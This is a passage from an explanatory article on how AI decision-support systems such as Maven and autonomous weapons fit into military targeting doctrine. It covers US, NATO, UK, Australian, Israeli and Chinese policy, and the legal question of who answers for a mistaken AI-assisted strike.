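# Military AI doctrine and the chain of command: accountability for algorithmic decisions

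## How does an armed force choose what to attack, and where does AI come in?

Targeting is how an armed force decides what to attack, in what order and with what weapon. Several forces now use artificial intelligence for part of this work, mostly software that searches images and other sensor data for possible targets and shows them to staff officers. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments. The best-documented case is the American Maven Smart System. By early 2026, every US combatant command (the large headquarters that run American operations by region or function) held licences for it.

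On paper, in the United States and in NATO, a commander still decides what to attack and answers for the result. The problem of accountability for algorithmic decisions is whether that holds in practice when a program has found the target, ranked it and drafted the order. Accountability requires that someone can be identified as the person who made the decision, can explain it, and can face consequences for it, whether a reprimand, the loss of a command or a criminal trial. One of these conditions can be met without the others. For example, a signature on a target list identifies an officer, but the officer may not know why a particular building was on it.

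### Command, doctrine and law

The chain of command is the line of authority that carries orders down and responsibility up. In a large operation, political leaders are at the top, followed by a joint force commander, then the component commanders who lead the land, sea, air and special forces, and then the units, aircrews and gun batteries. A commander can delegate authority to a subordinate. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) calls the power to approve an attack "target engagement authority" and allows its holder to pass it further down only with permission.

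Doctrine is a force's official guidance on how it fights. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes it as the "fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), requires American commanders to follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else.

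Commanders do not have that latitude with the law. Several other kinds of rule sit between law and doctrine. Policy is what a government or defence ministry requires beyond the law. An order directs a particular force to do a particular thing. Rules of engagement set out when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons in a given operation; in NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves them. Targeting direction may be stricter than the law but never looser, so an attack can be lawful and still forbidden. Allies also disagree on some points. The United States attached ten reservations to the NATO text in 2021, including one rejecting the presumption that a normally civilian object is civilian in case of doubt.

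The law in question is international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and three of its principles run through every targeting decision.

Distinction means that a force may attack only enemy fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, but NATO members interpret this condition differently.

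An attack on a target that passes that test must also be proportionate. The civilian death, injury and damage the attacker expects must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Harm and advantage have no common unit, so someone has to judge whether the harm is excessive.

The duty to take precautions in attack requires an armed force to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military or the harm would be excessive. NATO takes "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available at the time. The people involved are judged on what they knew or should have found out, not on what came to light afterwards.

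### One target, from objective to assessment

Suppose an enemy brigade keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town. American and NATO doctrine both divide the process from intention to result into six phases, called the targeting cycle, though in practice staffs work on several at once.

An armed force starts with an objective, such as stopping rocket fire on a port. The joint force commander is responsible for this phase. Political leaders have already set limits; in NATO, the Council approves the broad sets of targets that the force may consider. Within those limits, the commander states the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and who else, if anyone, may approve targets.

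The next step is target development, in which intelligence analysts work down from a system (the brigade's rocket supply) to its components (storage sites) to a single building. They estimate how soon the loss of the warehouse would slow the launchers and how quickly the enemy could replace it, and they gather the evidence in an electronic target folder. If the building might have been misidentified or might also serve civilians, an American commander can ask the wider intelligence agencies to check it, a step called vetting. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The agencies' answers do not bind the commander, who can attack despite their doubts. The answers are meant to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so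 an agency that agrees with the commander does not share the blame.

The warehouse still needs validation. In NATO, a board chaired by the commander or a delegate confirms that the target serves the objective, complies with the law and the rules of engagement, and is supported by credible sources. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on certain weapons. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on that list, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015, since superseded), had separate stages for identifying entries, verifying them, approving them and changing their status. The last stage is important because buildings change their use, and the list can't protect people if its entries are out of date.

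A legal adviser should take part in targeting from the beginning, reviewing targets and asking for more intelligence when there is too little. The role is advisory, and NATO leaves responsibility for targeting with the commander. The adviser's American equivalent, the staff judge advocate, has the same role.

In the third phase, planners match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended harm to civilians and their property. Certified analysts make the estimate by modeling how the harm changes with the weapon, the method and the time of the attack. An American analyst qualifies in a five-day course of roughly 40 hours, including 12 hours of practical exercises, according to a syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). The analyst is responsible for the estimate, and the commander must decide what to do with it. US doctrine does not allow that decision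 to rest on a numerical process alone. When the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

Planners then present a draft list of targets in order of priority, and the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes it. In NATO, the approved list is itself a formal order to the component commands. A responsible person is easier to identify at this step than at any other. But the commander approves targets as a list, and the American air planning process routinely handles hundreds of them in each cycle, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. NATO still expects the commander to judge, for each target, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It also requires formal records of the decisions and the advice behind them, above all during target development and approval. Without these records, the explanation that forms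 the second part of accountability depends on memory.

Component commanders turn the target list into orders, and units plan the missions. Firing requires positive identification, which is a reasonable certainty that the object in the sights is the military objective described in the target folder. The aircrew or gun crew also has its own responsibility. If a school bus pulls up at the warehouse, the crew may have to suspend the attack even though the warehouse is on the list.

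In the last step, assessment, intelligence staff estimate the damage to the target and its surroundings, and operations staff examine how the weapons performed. Together they recommend either striking again or removing the target from the list. NATO's assessment also includes a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties.

NATO places individual responsibility "at all levels" throughout, including governments. That wording rules out the excuse that somebody else was in charge, but it does less to establish which of a dozen people should explain a particular mistake.

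### When the target will not wait

The warehouse does not move, so a force can spend days planning an attack on it. Doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. Staff develop and validate a known target in advance, then schedule the attack or hold it ready on call. If a truck leaves the warehouse with a load of rockets, attacking it calls for dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that appear or become urgent within the current period of operations, usually 24 hours.

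American doctrine breaks dynamic targeting into six quick steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. If the target is a truck, for example, a sensor picks it up, analysts confirm what and where it is, and sensors keep it in view. Operations staff validate it against the law and the rules of engagement, estimate the collateral damage and choose a weapon, and whoever holds the delegated authority approves the attack. The component that carries out the attack controls it and makes a first assessment. Only the joint force commander may classify a target as "time-sensitive", meaning so important or dangerous that the force will accept more risk to hit it quickly. The decision to fire can be made much lower in the chain of command, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving it to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crews.

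The same legal tests apply to the truck and the warehouse, but doctrine lets analysts describe a dynamic target, such as the truck, in less detail before the strike, as long as the intelligence meets the operational and legal requirements. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the targeting steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process.

How much of a war is fought through dynamic targeting therefore matters. A planned air attack takes about 72 hours from guidance to execution, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the capacity for dynamic air targets as quite limited, because commanders hold back only a few aircraft for them. But Michael Kurilla, the general who led US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, until 2025, said in a talk that his command had built a system that could "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets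 every 24 hours". Lyngaas reported the remark for CNN in 2026, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Kurilla may have been using "dynamically" loosely. If he meant it in the doctrinal sense, the procedure for exceptions has become an ordinary way of fighting, and attacks are now routinely made with less documentation.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Two kinds of system are used in the targeting cycle, and public debate often confuses them. An AI decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets or plans for a person to decide on. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action.

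The second kind, autonomous weapons, predates the current interest in AI. In the 1980s the United States fielded the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems, which can engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch them to that mode. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles steered themselves by matching the terrain below to stored maps, but they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here, because people had already picked their targets.

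| Step | Who answers for it | What decision support can do | What an autonomous weapon does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective and guidance | Joint force commander | Summarise reports, compare likely enemy moves | Nothing |
| Target development | Intelligence staff for the evidence; commander or delegate for validation | Detect objects in images, nominate and rank them | Nothing; people set the kinds of target in advance |
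| Weapon choice and damage estimate | Component commander; certified analysts | Propose pairings of weapon and target | Nothing; people choose the weapon and where to use it |
| Approval | Commander with engagement authority | Display the file, route the request | Removes the separate approval of each target; a person approves activation |
| Strike | Component commander and crew | Send target data and fire orders after approval | Selects the target and engages it |
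| Assessment | Intelligence and operations staff | Compare images, store results | Nothing, unless its sensors record the result |

Decision support can be used in every step, while an autonomous weapon takes over only a short part of the process near the end. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Jesse Crifasi, a retired US Army targeting officer who now works in the defence industry, finds a use for some form of AI in each step of the Army's targeting method (decide, detect, deliver, assess), from modelling the enemy's options to estimating damage. He also wants doctrine to specify the points at which a person must intervene. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process AI may be used. US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not specify what is appropriate.

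Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons are less distinct than their definitions suggest. A modern decision-support system can also help carry out an attack. Once a person approves a target, Maven can automatically send the target data and the fire order to the right artillery unit. Software then handles much of the work before and after the approval, and only that approval keeps the system from being classed as an autonomous weapon.

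### Maven and the team of twenty

Maven began with a 2017 Pentagon memorandum that set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations. In 2020 the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, began developing the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which ranged from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets. The first trial did not go especially well. The corps and its contractors then revised the software in 90-day cycles, and by 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting.

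*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) gives the fullest account of what the system does. It combines data from many military and commercial sensors, including satellites that Army fire-support staff could not easily access before. Computer-vision algorithms detect objects in images and highlight possible targets for analysts to review. A soldier can select and nominate a target, and the software sends the request to the officer who approves it, then to the firing unit, and then back to analysts who assess the damage. The system also shows friendly forces on a map and limits what each user sees by role and security clearance. Previously, people moved detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted by Lyngaas. John Cogbill, a general in the corps, said the point of the original exercise was "shortening a kill chain", the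 sequence from detection to attack (MeriTalk, 2024).

Soldiers told Probasco's team that they had noticed the algorithms getting worse at detection when the weather changed, and had worked with the developers to improve them. Attentive users caught the problem, but it shows that a system can lose accuracy in the field even when no one has altered it.

Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and American forces used it in the war with Iran in 2026, according to press accounts. That year the Pentagon also decided to make it a program of record, a lasting part of the defence budget (CSET, *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*, 2026).

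Much of its reputation rests on a comparison with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports that the corps, using Maven and roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in that invasion with more than 2,000 staff. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American military history.

The comparison measures how many people a headquarters needs to process targets at a given level of performance. It does not measure how often analysts identified targets correctly or how many civilians an attack would have harmed. It also compares a wartime cell with one tested in exercises, where no civilians live near the targets, and satellites and networks improved in the two decades between them. Probasco's evidence came from interviews with people who built or used the system and from watching one exercise in June 2023. She left out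 operational details because the system is in service. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco stated the claim more firmly, writing that 20 soldiers accomplished work that had required 2,000, and they treat this as the standard that other military tasks might reach.

For accountability, it matters what the other 1,980 people were doing, and the headcount doesn't show this. If most of them copied coordinates from one system into another, removing them loses nothing and probably reduces errors. If some of them were second readers who caught a wrong grid reference or asked why a building was on the list, removing them also removed a check. Army leaders hope that Maven will let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as to strike it. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds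 per decision.

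## What does military doctrine now say about who decides?

Whether 72 seconds is long enough depends on what a person has to do in that time, and published military standards are too general to settle the question. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The main American text is binding Pentagon policy, while NATO's is a statement of principles. The Pentagon has not released the American doctrine manual that covers AI in targeting most fully.

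### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A directive is standing policy that binds the whole department, ranks above doctrine and stays in force until the leadership replaces it. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires developers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

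The directive's requirement for "appropriate levels" of human judgment applies to a weapon's design, so a weapon can meet it even if the officer using it exercises very little judgment. The people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon have a separate duty to act with "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive defines neither term.

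How much review a weapon gets depends on whether it is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the research group FAS quoted when it came out, described a weapon that can act without further intervention by a "human operator". The 2023 text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

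In the earlier example, a truck leaves a warehouse with a load of rockets. If an operator selects that truck on a screen and launches a drone that homes in on it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it loses its radio link and finishes the flight alone. If the operator sends the drone over a valley to hit any rocket truck its sensors detect, it is autonomous, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific target group. A particular formation of enemy tanks does count. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that aircraft had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt them one by one, or whether the commander who approved the formation as a target has in any real sense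 decided on those attacks.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice. Before formal development, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the same officials must approve it again, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In this second review, they must verify that commanders and operators have exercised appropriate judgment with the weapon in demonstrations, that a monitoring regime is in place, and that lawyers have completed their review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the environment requires new approvals.

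Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this senior review. So are supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people. Patriot and Aegis fit this exemption when they shoot down missiles automatically. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and another covers autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review, and must still meet the requirement about human judgment. In urgent cases the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, though Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

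The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though people often think it does. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 version to reporters, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and was "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, a list of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but a later Breaking Defense article found no major new limits in it. It is not public whether any offensive autonomous weapon has passed the review. According to Just Security, there was no known report of one in American service and no known Pentagon statement ruling it out.

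### Why decision support falls outside it

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven displays targets and passes on orders but carries no warhead, so on the ordinary reading it does not need review by the three officials. Maven does perform some functions listed in the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon: identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and setting priorities. But the definition lists them as functions of a weapon, and a purely semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review anyway.

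Suppose Maven flags the rocket truck and puts it at the top of the list. An officer approves, the software sends the coordinates to a howitzer, and the crew fires ordinary shells. The directive also excludes unguided munitions, so it would not cover anything in that sequence, even though software handled most of the steps before the shot. A drone that chose between two trucks by itself would need approval from three of the Pentagon's most senior officials.

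*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to end this mismatch by treating the AI-enabled kill chain, the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as a weapon system in its own right. The argument is persuasive, because the choice of target often determines who dies more than the choice of shell does. But it is hard to decide which software to include, since maps, databases and programs that summarise intelligence reports all feed into an attack. Three busy officials could hardly re-examine software that its developers revise every 90 days, as Maven's did. A rule limited to software that nominates or ranks targets would be easier to run. It would still have to deal with AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps in a row. Just Security also finds it unclear how the present definitions apply to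 them.

Existing rules cover decision support in the meantime. The law and joint targeting doctrine apply to any attack, whatever software the staff used. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI and keep personnel responsible for how they use it. A 2021 memo developed these principles into six tenets of responsible AI, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

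But a memo carries less weight than a directive or an instruction. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials working on ten AI projects, some of them tools for identifying targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but monitoring is one of the easier tenets to check.

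### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon announced in another memo in January 2026, quoted by KJZZ, that it would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". The memo sets strategy and did not replace Directive 3000.09.

On 5 June 2026 the President signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), published as the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). He gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update the directive and required an annual review. The aim was "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". He did not specify any change to the approvals, the exemptions or the phrase about human judgment.

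NSPM-11 also has a section headed "Accountability", under which commanders and heads of agencies remain answerable "at every level of command". The section covers only obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. Elsewhere the memorandum requires AI to operate in accordance with applicable laws and refers to minimising harm to civilians, but it does not mention the law of war by name.

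The deadline was 3 September 2026, but no revised directive seems to have appeared in public by early December, so the January 2023 text stands as the published policy. The Pentagon may have met the deadline and kept the revision internal. The law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of a change within 30 days, so Congress might know before the public does. The President also ordered two other documents for the same date, a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex. Either could matter more for decision support than a new directive, if the directive keeps its present scope.

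The Pentagon also plans a four-star headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operating capability. The command is still a concept. The President can create it himself, but some of its purchasing powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is doubtful.

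### The targeting manual the public cannot read

The joint targeting publication is the American text that deals most directly with AI in targeting. The military revised it in April 2026 without announcing the change. The revision is unclassified, but the latest edition available to the public is from 2018. Bloomberg News obtained the revision and described it in June, in a story that the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished. A Joint Staff spokesperson confirmed that the revision has a new chapter covering AI and puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm, but the public can read only the passages Bloomberg chose to quote.

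According to Bloomberg, the new chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which most writers call human on the loop. It also says that fast-moving wars and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

But other passages in the manual tell the force not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They warn of serious moral and legal dilemmas and call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the manual does not supply. An appendix on automation says commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for compliance with the law of war, whatever automated tool they use.

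At least in the passages Bloomberg quotes, the "actions" an AI system initiates could include both redirecting a surveillance drone and firing a missile. Human monitoring may be ample for the drone but far too little for the missile, and the appendix does not resolve this. It ensures that an officer can be identified after a bad strike, but an officer who was supervising a stream of actions started by software may be able to explain little about why the software started that one.

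When Bloomberg asked about the manual, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This mostly agrees with what the manual says about the present, provided that "AI technologies" excludes the older software in Patriot and Aegis. If the statement is also a promise about the future, it conflicts with the new chapter, unless the decisions that AI will initiate are not "critical", a term the official did not define. Commanders do not have to follow an assurance to a reporter, which ranks below every document described so far.

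### Britain, NATO, Australia, Israel and China

The British rules on military AI are in a Ministry of Defence publication, JSP 936, whose November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight". The ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, refers to "meaningful human control" exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement", according to an essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from campaigners, but under the British policy what it requires depends on the context.

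Britain's requirement that humans always choose targets may soon change. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reported in June that defence officials were considering lifting it. TecnoAndroid's *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, a weaker source, says that a formal review began in February and that the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested exceptional circumstances might justify removing human control. The official position is still that Britain does not intend to develop weapons that kill without human control.

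Britain is building a system to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the services, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as a "targeting superstructure". Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, find that a new government is strengthening its commitment to military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, says the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. If that is right, outsiders will struggle to judge whether oversight is "appropriate".

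NATO's principles of responsible use for AI, adopted in October 2021 and revised in July 2024, are political commitments among its members. The relevant principle calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care and adds that "clear human responsibility shall apply", but each member decides what this means for its own forces. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps 2025) cites NATO officials who acknowledge that members apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems.

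Australia's March 2026 policy requires AI in defence to be lawful, follow a set of values and have "proportionate controls". Lawfulness includes the Article 36 review, the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons, means and methods of warfare. According to The Cove's essay, this is the right policy, but it sets no operational standard for an officer who receives an AI recommendation. The doctrine on targeting and on the law of armed conflict, where such a standard would belong, is under review.

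For Israel, the public record consists mainly of statements. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported, based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers, that the military relied heavily on target lists from Lavender and approved them after little checking. The military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, that its systems are "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it", and that the report was wrong about its directives. Outsiders can't check either account against those directives because they are not public.

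China set out a diplomatic position in a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. To fit the paper's narrow description, a weapon would have to run without human control for the whole task and be impossible to stop once started. Few weapons that anyone wants to build would qualify. The paper addresses what a treaty might cover, not how Chinese commanders approve targets.

| Text and status | Standard | Scope | Who approves | Left undefined |
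|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (binding policy, 2023) | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Three senior officials, twice, for autonomous weapons without an exemption | "Appropriate"; how far a target group may change |
| US joint targeting publication (doctrine, April 2026, unreleased) | Commanders responsible; no over-reliance on AI | Joint targeting | The commander or a delegate | Which actions AI may initiate; the ethical guidelines |
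| UK JSP 936 and 2022 policy (ministry rules and policy) | Appropriate human oversight | AI in defence | A person chooses targets; officials are reconsidering this | What each context requires |
| NATO principles (political commitment, 2021, revised 2024) | Appropriate judgment and care; clear human responsibility | Members' military AI | Each member under its own rules | Confidence thresholds; how much checking |
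| Australian policy (March 2026) | Lawfulness, values, proportionate controls | AI in defence | The commander, with legal advice | What to verify when an AI recommends a strike |
| Israeli military's statements (2024) | AI aids human analysis | Lavender and similar systems | Officers, by the military's account | Minimum checks; the directives are unpublished |

### Ninety seconds with an ally's machine

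The essay on The Cove shows how these differences can affect a single officer. Its author presents the scene as an illustration, though one drawn by "someone who has been in the room".

At 02:47 an Australian commander in a coalition headquarters receives a strike recommendation produced by an ally's AI model. The target is one of seven on a list of dynamic targets, and an allied intelligence cell has spent sixteen hours studying daily movements around it. The commander has never met any of the cell's analysts. The screen shows a confidence of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike. An Australian legal officer, who gets thirty of those seconds, is on one radio, and an allied legal officer is on another.

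No procedure covers the situation, so the commander improvises and asks the Australian legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. The lawyer answers after a two-second pause. The commander then asks the allied intelligence staff a question and authorises the strike, which goes well. The author judges that the commander was lucky to have invented the right process.

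The essay does not give the lawyer's answer. If it was "theirs", the commander accepts a level of verification that another government chose, for a model that no Australian in the room built or reviewed. That may be a sensible way to run a coalition, but the commander still answers under Australian law. When Australia joined the first Additional Protocol, for example, it accepted a duty to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object is civilian. If the ally's cell does not apply that presumption, a doubtful building could reach the Australian screen as a validated target, with no sign of the doubt.

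Suppose instead that the answer was "ours". The commander has to verify the target to an Australian standard that doctrine has not set out, in the minute or so left after the legal advice. The allied cell did more than ten minutes of work for every second the commander has, so the commander has time to ask one good question but not to redo the analysis. The 0.94 does not help much either. Depending on how the ally built the model, it could be the model's certainty that the object is a certain kind of vehicle, or that a person belongs to a certain group. It does not measure whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.

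Kreps gives a simpler version of the problem, in which two allied teams receive the same surveillance feed but have different default settings. One team fires on the system's recommendation, while the other waits for a person to review it. The harms she describes are mainly delay, duplicated surveillance and wasted fuel, but the mismatch also weakens accountability. If the first team hits the wrong building, its officers can say they followed their own rules, the second team's officers can say they had not finished checking, and both may be right. Who is liable is a legal question. The allies could have agreed on a standard before the strike, but the policies leave the question to be argued afterward.

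The standards are more alike than the vignette might suggest. The essay calls them siblings and points to the legal tests they share: distinction, proportionality and precaution. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so for American forces these tests rest on customary law and other treaties. The forces differ on how much checking, training and record-keeping the tests require, which an officer with ninety seconds needs to know.

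### Why the wording stays general

Just Security recounts that American diplomats defended the standard's vagueness at the United Nations in 2016. They said it was deliberately flexible because the right level of human judgment changes with the environment. A US government paper of 2018 added that the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. The argument is reasonable, since a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, while a staff has days to study a warehouse as a possible target. A rule that two people must spend five minutes on every target would leave the ship undefended and add almost nothing to the study of the warehouse.

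General wording also makes it easier for governments to agree. At the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where decisions need consensus, more than 100 states pushed for new law, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding treaty. According to Banner and Backbone's newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), the talks ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Cove's essay reports that 42 states, not including Australia, endorsed "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. That standard is meant to be stricter, but Just Security considers it equally ambiguous, so adopting it alone would not have helped the commander at 02:47.

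A British official quoted by Semafor gave another reason for latitude, which is that adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". This is an argument for permissive rules, but such rules can still be precise. A government could specify, for example, that a drone may attack armoured vehicles inside a marked area without further approval once jamming has cut its link. Critics would dislike the rule, but they would know what it was, and an investigator could tell whether a unit had broken it.

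An investigator can't easily check whether a commander exercised the "appropriate" level of judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires. Many other parts of the directive could be audited, such as whether the right officials approved a weapon and whether operators have a clear way to switch it off. The vagueness also moves risk down the chain of command. Nobody asks how long a commander spent on a strike that goes well, but if it goes badly, superiors can decide afterwards that the judgment was not appropriate, even though they never told the commander what would have been. This problem becomes more pressing as forces push decisions to lower ranks, and RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends that European forces change how they delegate authority so that they can act faster.

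Kreps makes the testable proposal that services and coalitions agree on common confidence bands. A high-confidence identification could authorise immediate action, a medium one would require human review, and a low one would send analysts back for more evidence. This would have stopped her two teams from acting differently on the same feed. I find the top band hard to accept for attacks near civilians, because a confident identification of a truck doesn't show who is standing beside it. Confidence can also mislead when conditions change, and soldiers using Maven saw its detection get worse with the weather. Common thresholds would work better as a minimum for showing a target to a commander than as grounds for acting without one.

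A more promising compromise would keep the general phrase but require each force to write down, before an operation, what it means for a given system, kind of target and tempo. The Cove's essay calls for such a framework in Australia. The Pentagon already does part of this for autonomous weapons, because senior reviewers must verify that a weapon allows appropriate judgment when used as planned. The directive requires nothing equivalent for the software that puts targets on the screen.

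## Who is legally responsible when an AI-assisted strike is wrong?

A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command", Lyngaas reports. Like NATO's phrase "at all levels", this covers many people, and courts and military authorities have to be more specific. A mistaken strike can raise four kinds of legal responsibility, each with its own test.

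| Kind of responsibility | What an accuser must show | State of mind | Usual result of a mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct criminal liability | A person committed, ordered or assisted a war crime | Intent and knowledge at the International Criminal Court; recklessness has been enough elsewhere | No charge |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed a crime, and a superior who controlled them failed to prevent or punish it | The superior knew, or had good reason to know | No charge, because there is no underlying crime |
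| Military discipline | A person broke an order, a procedure or a duty | Carelessness can be enough | Reprimand, retraining, loss of command, or nothing |
| State responsibility | The armed forces broke a rule that binds the state | No general requirement of intent | Payment, often without accepting liability |

Mistaken strikes seldom meet either of the two criminal tests, with or without AI, because war crimes depend on what a person meant or knew. The grounds for discipline or state responsibility are easier to establish. But the force that made the mistake usually decides whether to discipline anyone, and governments rarely have to defend a strike in court.

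### Ordering or carrying out the attack

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers people who commit, order or assist in a war crime. Assistance counts only if the person meant to facilitate the crime, which excludes most engineers who write targeting software.

Killing civilians by mistake is not in itself a war crime. The crimes closest to a bad targeting decision are intentionally attacking civilians or civilian objects, and launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be clearly excessive. A conviction normally requires both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, the accused must have wanted it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

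An officer who sincerely mistakes a flour depot for a rocket store lacks the state of mind required for a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence whenever it negates that state of mind, and the Statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer can therefore perform badly by approving a target after a careless glance, yet not commit a war crime.

Other courts have set a lower standard. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. It accepted awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow as enough for ordering a crime.

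A gun crew that fires on the wrong building can plead superior orders as a defence, but only if its members had a legal duty to obey, did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Most crews would qualify, because they cannot tell from the coordinates alone whether the target is wrong. The officer who approved the target could not use this defence by citing the software's recommendation, because it is not an order from a superior.

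### Command responsibility in its legal sense

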